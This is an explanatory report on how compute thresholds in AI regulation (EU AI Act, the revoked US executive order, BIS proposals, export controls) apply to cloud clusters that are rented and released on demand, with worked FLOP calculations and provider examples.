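# Counting compute for regulatory thresholds when cloud clusters are created and released on demand

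## What do compute thresholds count, and in what units?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a legal duty applies. The duty is usually to report to a government, or to test an AI model and guard it against theft. The United States set such thresholds in an October 2023 executive order that it later revoked, and the European Union has one in its AI Act, in force since August 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets closer scrutiny. Choosing that quantity becomes awkward when companies rent their machines, because a cloud customer can assemble a large cluster of AI chips at short notice and give it back hours or weeks later.

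Suppose a company rents 5,000 H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre chips made for AI work, for two weeks. It then returns them and rents another 5,000 from a different provider for two more weeks, perhaps to continue training the same model. A regulator could count this compute in four ways, none of them wrong, that lead to different legal results. The regulator could record 5,000 chips, the number the company had at any one time, or 10,000, the total it rented over the four weeks. The regulator could also add up the hours of chip time on the two bills, which come to 3.36 million, or estimate how much arithmetic the chips did.

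Regulators look at computation because it correlates loosely with what a model can do and is fairly easy to measure. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm if misused. They add that a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and that reducing it to stay under a limit generally produces a weaker model. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data, and because cost rises with computation, thresholds mostly exclude small firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the broader claim that control over computation could help governments see who is developing what, direct resources to beneficial uses and enforce prohibitions.

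Heim and Koessler concede that the link between compute and danger is weak. More compute tends to lower a model's training error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these correlations is imperfect. Algorithms also improve over time, so the same capability takes less compute. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and leaving most decisions about safety measures to later tests. Two years later, *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly calls training thresholds a useful pre-screen, and points out that they place no duty on the compute a finished model uses when it runs.

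### Amounts, rates and chip-hours

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. FLOP counts the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week, that makes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if the chip runs at full speed throughout.

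The abbreviations for computing speed and total computation are easy to confuse because they can differ only in whether the last letter is capitalized. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses "FLOPS" for speed, as chip makers do, while *Beyond Training* uses "FLOPs" for a total. If a threshold of 10²⁰ is a total, one A100 can reach it in under four days, but if it is a number of operations per second, reaching it takes a very large data centre.

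A chip's peak rate is the highest number of operations per second that its circuits can perform. It depends on numerical precision, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but numbers coarser. NVIDIA (2022), in a technical post on the H100's design, says that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the rate. The rate doubles again with sparsity, in which half of a model's parameters (the values it learns in training) are zeros in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16-bit and 3,958 trillion at 8-bit, and both figures assume sparsity. The rates for ordinary "dense" arithmetic are half as high, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit and twice that at 8-bit. Anyone who copies the product page's figures into a compliance form will therefore overstate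 the capacity of a dense training cluster by a factor of two.

Rules differ in how they treat numerical precision. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A training job therefore has roughly the same total in 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, though it finishes sooner in 8-bit because each chip performs more operations per hour. US export controls instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 at either precision (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8). TPP thus removes most of the effect of precision, but nobody can convert it into FLOP without knowing the bit length.

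Chips in real use run well below their peak rate. The share of that rate that a workload achieves is called utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilisation between 20% and 60% for training language models. Chips fall short of their peak because part of the chip often sits idle until data arrives from memory, and some calculations cannot begin until others have finished.

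The last unit, the chip-hour, comes from billing. It is one chip assigned to one customer for one hour, and the customer is billed for it whether the chip was busy or idle. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), providers can bill for on-demand machines in units ranging from seconds to hours, and for reserved machines in units ranging from days to months.

### Four things a rule can count

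With these units a rule can count four quantities, and each of them follows from the one before.

**Installed capacity** is the peak rate of all the chips an operator has in place, whoever uses them. If the company's first provider has 20,000 H100s, its installed capacity is 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at the dense 16-bit rate. The US executive order had a test of this kind for large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the test as 10²⁰ operations per second combined with a network faster than 100 Gbit/s.

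**Allocated capacity** is the peak rate available to one customer at a given moment, calculated by multiplying installed capacity by the share assigned to that customer. The company has a quarter of the provider's chips, so its allocated capacity is 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 uses this kind of measure, since it depends on whether a data centre gives certain foreign-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in aggregate (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

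*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term "compute budget" for allocated capacity multiplied by duration, which is the most the customer could have computed in that time. If capacity is measured in chips instead of FLOP/s, the result is in **chip-hours**, so 5,000 chips for 336 hours is 1.68 million chip-hours. None of the legal thresholds named here uses chip-hours directly, but providers already have this figure on their invoices.

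Multiply the compute budget by utilisation and what remains is the number of **operations performed**. At 40% utilisation the company's first fortnight comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP belongs here, as did the executive order's 10²⁶ for training a model. The Commission's guidelines put the last steps into one formula,

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the utilisation. When the number of chips changes along the way, the developer can apply the formula to each period and add up the results. One of the Commission's own examples starts from nothing more than a published figure of 370,000 H100-hours. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, it arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

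For the company's two rentals, on the assumption that the second provider is as large as the first, the four quantities look like this:

| Quantity | First fortnight | Both fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity of the provider | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at each of two providers |
| Allocated capacity | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Chip-hours | 1.68 million | 3.36 million |
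| Operations performed, at 40% utilisation | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The amounts double from one column to the next, but the allocated rate stays the same because the two sets of chips never ran at the same time. The 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP belong to one model only if the company continued the same training job. If it ran several jobs, its total is only an upper bound for the largest of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* makes this point about customer totals in general.

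Each step down the table also requires more information. An operator can work out its installed capacity from an inventory. Allocated capacity and chip-hours require records of who had which machines and when. Operations performed also depend on utilisation, which varies from job to job and makes the uncertainty large. The company's first fortnight comes to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 20% utilisation and 3.6 × 10²⁴ at 60%. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, but a provider that knows only the chip-hours and guesses 40% could be wrong by much more than that. The developer can be more accurate, because it can measure utilisation, or estimate the operations from the size of the model and of its training data without using hardware figures. Erben and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sevilla and others, which found that the two methods typically agree, and differ by a factor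 of two at most, even when some of the inputs are guesses.

However, the argument for regulating compute is mostly about operations. Heim and Koessler's case concerns the total used to train a model. They treat the executive order's capacity test as a separate kind of threshold, which applies to possessing machines that the owner could use to train models or to run them. Capacity is therefore the easiest quantity to establish but the least related to the reason for counting.

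### From chips to totals and back

The two US figures, 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster and 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run, make a convenient worked example. One H100 peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 chips.

At 8-bit precision, about half as many chips are enough, and at the 8-bit sparse rate on NVIDIA's product page, about 25,000 are enough. If a capacity threshold does not specify the precision and whether sparsity counts, the number of chips of the same model needed to reach it can therefore vary by a factor of four.

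Now let the 101,000 chips train a model at 40% utilisation. They perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations each second, and

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. In chip-hours this is roughly 70 million, and at the same utilisation the figure holds for any combination of chips and time. The company with 5,000 H100s would need some 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It would reach the European figure of 10²⁵ in about 59 days, a little over four of its fortnights.

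Published conversions between chips and operations should be used with care because they do not always give every input. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At NVIDIA's dense 16-bit peak for the H100, those numbers give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate only works if each chip peaks at about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, well below NVIDIA's figure. A gap of this size is acceptable in a rough illustration, but it could decide a case near a legal limit.

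Some proposals for international agreements would set thresholds for both processing speed and total compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements, four of which specify thresholds. One of the four sets its limit at 16 H100s, which avoids any dispute about peak rates but ties the rule to a single product. The two it lists under the names Miotti and Aguirre would license or monitor processing speeds above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s respectively, and both would do the same for totals above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company in the example, with 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is over both speed thresholds and at about half the threshold for totals.

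*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends that providers estimate the rate as well as the total, because a customer who trains a model in stages, with a new provider or account for each stage, can keep every provider's total below the threshold. In the example, the company's second provider has a record of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no record of the first fortnight. But it knows that it assigned the company 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and it can work out that a cluster of that size would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months.

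## How does a cloud create and release a tightly coupled cluster?

A tightly coupled cluster is a group of machines joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job in sync. Large training jobs need one because the chips have to combine their results after every small training step, so a single slow link delays the rest. Some other large jobs don't need one. *Thunder from the Cloud*, by the satellite-imagery company Descartes Labs, gives the example of cleaning satellite images, which huge numbers of processors can do together while exchanging very little data. Weather simulations do need a tightly coupled cluster, because each processor repeatedly needs results from the others.

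A cloud provider creates a tightly coupled cluster from chips, cables and switches that are already in a data centre and that another customer may have been using an hour earlier. The provider assigns certain machines to one customer until a set time, and lets those machines exchange data with each other but not with other customers' machines. When the rental ends, the provider deletes these assignments and the hardware stays in place.

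### The pool of machines

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out AI chips from pools called UltraClusters. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 UltraClusters*, each pool has thousands of machines on one fast network in a single Availability Zone, which is a group of neighbouring data centres. A machine with eight H100 chips can exchange up to 3,200 Gbit/s with the rest of the pool, or 400 Gbit/s per chip. A larger unit with 72 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips can exchange up to 28,800 Gbit/s, also 400 Gbit/s per chip. AWS's older machines with A100 chips have 400 Gbit/s for the whole machine.

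All of these speeds exceed the 100 Gbit/s in the cluster test of the revoked US executive order, as do the links of some machines without AI chips. For example, the Hpc8a, which AWS introduced in February 2026, has 192 ordinary processor cores and a 300 Gbit/s connection. AWS's *Announcing new high performance computing Amazon EC2 Hpc8a instances* (2026) recommends it for tightly coupled work such as weather forecasting and fluid dynamics. Customers can rent it on demand in Ohio and Stockholm.

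The pool does not change from one rental to the next, so a customer who wants 5,000 H100s on one network can get them only where a provider has already wired that many together.

### From request to running job

The customer first states what kind of machine it wants, how many and for how long. The provider then checks whether the request fits within the customer's quota, the most that account may rent, and whether enough machines are free. A customer with a high quota may still find too few machines available. Microsoft describes quotas on Azure, its cloud service, as credit limits, not capacity guarantees.

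A reservation removes that uncertainty. Amazon's version for AI chips is the Capacity Block, which AWS describes as "carved out of" an UltraCluster. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, the customer specifies the type and number of machines, the duration, and the earliest and latest dates that would suit it. AWS replies with an offer that includes a start time, a location and a price based on supply and demand at that moment. The term can be any whole number of days up to 14 or weeks up to 26.

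Customers can book a block up to eight weeks ahead, but according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* they cannot cancel, move or split it afterwards. They can extend it if the job takes longer than expected. AWS added extensions in November 2024, along with near-immediate starts and six-month terms (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*, 2024).

Customers can also rent machines by the hour without a reservation, if any are free. Or they can rent spare machines, called "spot" capacity, at a lower price if they accept that the provider can take them back at short notice. This is a problem for tightly coupled work, because losing one machine can stop the whole job.

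Next the provider has to find machines that are close together, because data that crosses more switches arrives later. AWS does this automatically inside a Capacity Block, but in other rentals the customer has to ask for it. *Usability Evaluation of Cloud for HPC Applications* (Sochat, Milroy and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three clouds for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and describes how each handles the request. AWS packs the machines closely in one Availability Zone, and Azure keeps them in a single data centre. Google could place up to 150 machines together in one zone at the time of the tests, and has since raised the limit to 1,500.

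The chosen machines still share switches with other customers' machines, so the provider has to keep each customer's traffic separate. On InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, the provider does this with partition keys. A partition key is a number assigned to a group of machines, and two machines can exchange InfiniBand traffic only if they share a key.

According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning*, a setup guide for a data-centre management program called NICo, the customer first creates a partition and attaches machines to it. NICo records the request, and a background process checks for missing memberships, by default once a minute, and adds them. The machines are ready for use only after the process has confirmed the change. The network itself enforces the partition, regardless of the physical wiring, so a customer cannot bypass it by reconfiguring a machine.

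On Azure, the boundary is a "scale set", a group of virtual machines that the customer manages as one. Microsoft tells customers to put machines in the same set if they need to communicate over InfiniBand. Microsoft's *Set up Message Passing Interface for HPC* also mentions partition keys on Azure. Instead of InfiniBand, AWS uses Amazon's own network card, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), which lets data bypass the operating system. AWS's *Get started with EFA and MPI for HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* explains that the customer must write a rule allowing all traffic between the machines in a named group.

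A cluster's boundary is therefore a setting, and the customer controls part of it. NVIDIA expects a customer to create one partition for each workload. A customer with 1,000 chips in one partition has one cluster of 1,000. The customer can split them evenly between two partitions to make two clusters of 500 without moving any cables, and can rejoin them by updating the settings.

The machines then need software. The provider or the customer prepares an image, and every machine starts from a copy of it. The image is a saved disk containing the operating system, the network drivers and the libraries that programs use to exchange data. In AWS's EFA guide, the customer sets up one temporary machine, saves its disk as an image and launches the cluster from that image. Together AI, a smaller provider that specialises in AI, installs most of this software in advance.

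A scheduler then decides which job runs on which machines. The usual choices are Slurm, which comes from scientific computing, and Kubernetes, which comes from web services. Because a scheduler can divide the machines among several jobs, one cluster can train several models at once.

The last step before handover is testing, since one bad cable or overheating chip can slow the whole cluster. Together AI runs each machine under load, tests the links between machines, and then does a short training run to check whether the cluster reaches its expected speed and utilisation. It therefore knows how well the hardware can perform on a standard job, although the customer's own job may perform worse. Verda's *Instant Cluster Release Notes* say that Verda, another small provider, runs a similar network test on pairs of machines every six hours and trains two language models for a few steps every week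 on the customer's cluster.

### Release and reassignment

Every AWS Capacity Block ends at 11:30 UTC. AWS sends an automatic notice at 10:50, and at 11:00 it starts shutting down whatever is still running. It uses the last half hour to clean the machines for the next customer. Cleaning the larger GB200 units takes an hour.

Cleaning has to undo the network settings and remove the old data. When a customer gives up a machine, NICo deletes its memberships and marks it as awaiting cleanup. No other customer can have the machine until the background process confirms that the old memberships are gone. The partition stays in NICo's database until the customer deletes it, even if it has no members left.

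A chip's own memory can still hold part of the previous customer's model. Verda announced in July 2026 that, between customers, it now stops any program still using a chip's memory and then overwrites all of that memory with zeros. Previously, it overwrote only the part that was already free.

The customer's work can outlast the cluster. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that they can resume from. Together AI sells storage that lasts longer than the cluster and charges for it separately. A company can save a checkpoint on Friday, give back its machines, and continue on different ones the following week. The provider also keeps its billing records.

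After release, the chips, cables and switches are still in place, but the machines no longer form a cluster. If the same customer orders the same number of chips a week later, it may get different ones.

### Speed, size and length of rental

The table compares AWS's limits with those in Together AI's *Together GPU Clusters*. Both sets of limits apply to clusters that a customer can book online without negotiating a contract. The AWS chip counts assume eight chips per machine.

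| Service | Time to start | Largest size | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Capacity Blocks | From 30 minutes | 512 chips per block, 2,048 across all blocks | 1 to 182 days |
| Together AI, on demand | Minutes | 256 chips | By the hour, no commitment |
| Together AI, reserved | Minutes | More than 4,000 chips | Up to 6 months |

AWS applies its upper limit of 256 machines to all of an organisation's accounts combined. Azure by default allows at most 100 virtual machines to share an InfiniBand network in one scale set, and Microsoft will raise this to 300 on request. With eight chips per virtual machine, these limits would be 800 and 2,400 chips.

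The fastest start times are sometimes for clusters that are not tightly coupled. SF Compute, which rents out AI chips without long contracts, says in *GPU clusters* that its virtual machines start in about five minutes. Those machines did not yet have InfiniBand, which the company planned to add in the third quarter of 2026. Until then, it offered InfiniBand only on another type of cluster, which customers had to contact the company to get.

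These limits allow a good deal of computation. One of Together AI's customers, Fractal's AI laboratory, describes renting large clusters for 24 to 48 hours and then returning them. At Together AI's price of $3.99 per chip-hour, 256 H100s for 48 hours cost about $49,000. At 40% utilisation, they perform 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in that time, less than a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

AWS's limits allow much more, and a customer could in principle cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with machines booked through a website. Training one model on 2,048 H100s, the most AWS allows across several blocks, would reach the threshold in about 143 days at 40% utilisation, within the maximum term of 182 days. This may be hard in practice, because AWS would need to have that many chips free for almost five months, and AWS describes close placement only for machines within a single block.

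The company in the earlier example could not get its 5,000 H100s from AWS this way. It would need 625 machines, well over twice the limit, so it would have to negotiate. Together AI's reserved service might come close, but its page lists H100 clusters only up to 256 chips, and its larger clusters use newer chips.

The largest AI developers rent on long contracts. *Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, a review by Nanos, Nishball and Patel for the research firm SemiAnalysis, mentions that OpenAI agreed to pay AWS $38 billion over seven years for machines with GB200 and GB300 chips. Long contracts can leave less capacity for other customers. Verda told its customers in January 2026 that it had moved most of its short-term capacity to "a few dedicated customers" and expected to have more in the spring.

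### Independent tests

Nanos and colleagues tried to set up a cluster of only four machines, with eight H200 chips each, through HyperPod, AWS's managed service for AI clusters. It took them 14 hours and four attempts, with help from five AWS engineers. The first attempt failed because they had not ordered enough machines to control the cluster. On the second, one machine failed to connect to the shared storage and the system undid the whole setup. On the third, AWS had run out of the type of machine they had chosen as the controller. The fourth worked because they picked a different type and added the machines one at a time.

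Even without errors, each attempt could take about two hours, and AWS's most thorough health checks take another one to two hours. AWS's figure of 30 minutes is only the earliest that a reservation can begin, and a customer may need several more hours after that before it can start training. On a one-day rental, those hours are a significant share of the billed chip-hours.

Sochat and colleagues wanted 256 of the newest chips they could find on AWS, Azure and Google, but no provider could supply that many of a recent type. To run the same test on all three clouds, they had to use the V100, which was three generations old. Their budget was $49,000 per cloud, so a larger customer might have fared better, and they warn that results like theirs go out of date quickly. Their experience still shows that a published maximum doesn't guarantee supply. Together AI also makes its on-demand service subject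 to "real-time availability".

### Temporary machines on the TOP500 list

The TOP500 ranks the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It is a list of named machines, but it has also included clusters from Amazon's cloud, where customers rent computing capacity. Amazon's own entries include three clusters, from 2010, 2011 and 2013, and the last ran at 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

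In April 2019 a customer did the same with rented machines. Descartes Labs rented spot capacity on AWS over the Easter weekend and asked for close placement through the usual form, without special help from Amazon. The cluster had 41,472 processor cores and reached 1.93 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over ordinary 25 Gbit/s links. The company paid about $5,000 by credit card and estimated that building a machine of that speed would have cost $20 million to $30 million. The cluster ranked 136th on the June 2019 TOP500 list and, according to TOP500's *Descartes Labs*, stayed on the next three lists.

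Two years later Descartes Labs ran a bigger test, which AWS describes in *Planetary-Scale Computing*. This time the company worked with Amazon's engineers and reserved capacity for 48 hours in early June 2021. It used 4,096 machines with 172,692 cores and reached 9.95 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 66% of their theoretical peak. The run ended at 11:56 a.m. on 4 June, and by 12:20 p.m. the company had stopped every machine.

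The cluster entered the list that month in 40th place. Five years later, in June 2026, it was still listed, in 190th place, having fallen only because faster machines had joined. The details of the entry are also doubtful. TOP500's *Amazon EC2 Instance Cluster us-east-1a* gives 2019 as the year of installation and names one type of machine, while AWS describes six types that Descartes Labs started in June 2021.

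The TOP500 organisers seem to exclude such entries. In their 2026 call for submissions, they expect machines to be "persistent and available for use for an extended period of time", and reserve the right to leave out any assembled only to run Linpack. The Descartes Labs clusters do not easily fit this rule. AWS notes that Descartes Labs regularly ran jobs as large as the 2019 test for its customers, so the company could have assembled a similar cluster again whenever AWS had the machines. But that would make only the company's access to capacity persistent, and the list ranks machines. The organisers also ask readers to report entries that are no longer valid, which suggests that they depend on others to tell them when a machine is gone.

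Microsoft's entry has the opposite problem. Its Eagle system came third in November 2023 with 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and ServeTheHome reported that Microsoft then made it available to customers. At a conference the following year, Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said the test had used 14,400 H100s, only a fraction of the full system. Data Center Dynamics quoted him as saying that the system was by then "orders of magnitude bigger and changing every day and every hour".

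The list also measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI. Eagle's theoretical peak on the list is 8.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but the same 14,400 chips would peak at about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 17 times as much.

A government register could keep listing a cluster that its customer gave back years ago, or keep an old figure for a pool that has since grown many times over. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* lists Eagle at the same speed in November 2026 as three years earlier.

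## How do rules that count machines in one place treat a rented cluster?

The United States came close to having a government register of large AI clusters. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require anyone with a large enough cluster to report it (Executive Order 14110). In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to make these reports quarterly.

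President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have issued a final rule based on its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. In February 2026, a website that tracks federal rules listed no final rule for the proposal. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a government list of regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, does not include the proposal either. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew it.

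The revocation did not by itself remove the legal power BIS relied on, which comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. BIS already has regulations for surveying industry under that law, but nobody has to report anything under them until BIS sends a survey, according to *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Winston & Strawn. BIS sent surveys in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing very large models. Surveys would work less well for rented clusters, because BIS would first have to find out who was renting.

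### What counts as one cluster?

The order's definition, printed in the Federal Register (2023), has three conditions. The machines must be in a single data centre. Data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s must connect them "transitively", meaning that two machines count as connected if a chain of these fast links joins them through other machines. Together they must have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

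BIS's proposed version, in the Federal Register (2024), keeps the order's figure of 10²⁰ but raises the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and drops the single data centre condition. BIS gave no reason for either change. Under the order, the limit could be anywhere from about 25,000 to 101,000 H100s, depending on precision and sparsity. The proposal narrows this range by excluding sparsity and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The limit would then be about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 101,000 at 16-bit, and BIS did not specify which to use.

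Suppose a provider has 120,000 H100s on one fast network in one building, and never assigns more than 30,000 of them to the same customer. At the dense 16-bit rate, the whole pool peaks at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is over the limit, and the largest customer's share peaks at about 3.0 × 10¹⁹, which is under it.

Neither definition requires the machines to work on one job. A theoretical maximum depends only on the hardware, so the natural reading is that the pool is a cluster even if nobody uses it as a single machine. The provider could object that its network partitions stop different customers' machines from exchanging data, so no chain of fast connections joins all 120,000 chips. The drafters did not specify whether "connected" means joined by cables or allowed by the network settings to exchange data.

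If the settings define a cluster, the number of clusters changes whenever a customer arrives or leaves. A provider could also stay under the limit indefinitely by keeping every partition below 100,000 chips, even though it could merge them at any time. Defining a cluster by its cables seems more sensible for a register of who could train a very large model.

The network speed threshold is ambiguous too, because neither text specifies whether it applies to each link, each machine or each chip. AWS's older A100 machines share 400 Gbit/s among eight chips, so they meet both texts' thresholds if speed is counted per machine, but neither if it is counted per chip, at 50 Gbit/s.

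The US government had run into this kind of difficulty before. In 2006 it replaced its formula for measuring computer speed in export controls, and considered counting processors or including the speed of the connections between them. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), all the alternatives raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from vendors.

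Dropping the single-data-centre requirement matters for cloud services because some, such as AWS, may spread a customer's machines over several neighbouring buildings. A customer with 60,000 H100s in each of two buildings might have fallen outside the order's definition. Under BIS's version, they would count as one cluster if the links between the buildings were fast enough.

### Who possesses a rented cluster?

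The order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, and BIS proposed a duty on anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. Neither text defines these words. In everyday use, a tenant possesses a flat that somebody else owns, and a cloud customer could be said to possess machines that only it can use during the rental. But the provider keeps physical control throughout, since the machines stay in its building and it shuts them down when the rental ends.

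Several details suggest that the drafters had the owner or operator in mind. The order required reports to include the cluster's location and total computing power, which the provider would know best. When BIS estimated the effect on small businesses, it chose the industry category that includes "Computing Infrastructure Providers". The law firm Akin Gump described the duty as falling on AI developers and "hardware providers" in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

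In a separate provision, the order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model. The drafters wrote there that the customer "transacts" with the provider, not that it possesses anything. But they reused the cluster test, so until the department set other conditions, a training run counted only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met all three conditions. A foreign customer that divided the run between two data centres might therefore have gone unreported, however much computation it used.

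Another reason to treat the owner as possessing a rented cluster is that BIS's proposal covers only US persons, meaning US citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the United States. If only the customer possessed it, a company abroad could rent all 120,000 chips from a US provider and nobody would have to report the cluster.

Some evidence supports including customers as well. BIS wrote that exceeding the limits requires "access to vast computing power", and a customer has access. Whether customers should be included depends largely on what the register is for. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, another law firm's briefing, emphasises that the government wanted to assess the international competitiveness of US industry. A list of installed hardware is enough for that, and reports from customers would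 only duplicate it. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) announced the proposal, it said it also wanted to identify new capabilities at the frontier of AI research, and for that purpose it matters a great deal who is using the chips.

The owner of the pool would probably have had to report it, and a customer with a short rental probably would not. Long contracts are harder to classify. A company that has a whole building to itself for seven years is in much the same position as an owner, even if the provider employs the technicians. If BIS required reports from both the owner and the customer, it would have to match them to avoid counting the same chips twice, and the proposal contains no procedure for that. The remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on access and does not use the word "possession".

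### A cluster that lasts one day

Suppose that a US customer rents the entire pool for a day, and that renting counts as coming into possession. Neither the order nor the proposal has a minimum duration, so the cluster is large enough to report however briefly it exists. The order had no timetable for cluster reports, but BIS proposed notifications on the 15th of January, April, July and October, each covering plans for the next six months.

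If the customer decides on 20 April to rent the pool on 28 April, it has nothing to report on 15 April because it has no plan yet. By 15 July the rental has been over for 11 weeks, but BIS says in its Federal Register introduction to the proposal that reports would also cover activities "that occurred during that quarter", so the cluster should appear in the July report.

The wording of the regulation is less clear. Anyone who "engages in" a covered activity, or plans to within six months, has to send a notification. But the paragraph on timing only requires them to identify activities planned for the next six months. A customer could use this wording to argue that a finished rental is no longer a plan and doesn't have to be reported, though the introduction is probably a better guide to what BIS meant.

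Even on BIS's reading, the government would learn of the cluster long after the customer had returned it. BIS would then send questions, and the customer would have 30 days to answer. The proposal's required topics all concern AI models, including who possesses their weights (the values a model learns in training) and how well the developer protects them. BIS could ask about other things, but the required topics do not include the cluster's location or size, even though the order had called for both.

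Even after a one-day rental, the customer would also have to confirm, for each of the next seven quarters, that it had no new activities to report. In that day, at 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4% of the order's threshold for training a model.

The requirement to report plans could give earlier warning, but it fits cloud rentals poorly. Customers can book an AWS Capacity Block at most eight weeks ahead, and some blocks start within half an hour. In its request for comments, BIS referred to "having the intent" to develop a cluster within six months, but it did not explain how firm that intent has to be. A company might intend to rent 100,000 chips only if the price falls, or if any provider has that many free. The owner of the pool does not face this uncertainty, because its chips are there on every reporting date.

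### Supercomputers and floor space

Export controls instead set the boundary by volume. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. That space is equivalent to 400 equipment racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high, which would cover 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include the gaps between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

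These controls date from October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They concern goods sent abroad for use in a supercomputer, so the exporter has to consider the machine at the destination, and whether a customer possesses that machine is secondary.

The limit of 100 petaflops is much lower than the order's. Microsoft's Eagle entry on the TOP500 list implies about 59 trillion operations per second for each H100 at 64-bit precision, so roughly 1,700 H100s would reach it. With eight chips per machine, they would fit in the permitted space even with only one machine in each rack. AWS allows one organisation to book up to 2,048 chips through Capacity Blocks, so a customer could in principle use a website to assemble a cluster that meets the definition, if the machines were close enough together.

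The definition requires the machines to form a "system" but does not specify a network speed. BIS defines a system as a combination of parts that "operate together to perform a function". If one customer trains a model on 1,700 chips, the machines easily qualify. The case is more doubtful if 17 customers each rent 100 chips. Their jobs are unrelated, but the machines share cooling, switches and management software, and together they perform the function of running a cloud service. BIS adds that a supercomputer typically has thousands of closely coupled processor cores, but this describes the usual case and does not settle the question.

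When a rule measures volume, its treatment of a rented cluster can depend on where the provider places the chips. If one customer's 1,700 chips are in adjacent racks, they fit within 41,600 cubic feet, but if they are scattered across a very large hall, they may not. The customer may not know how the provider has arranged them.

### A limit of 16 chips

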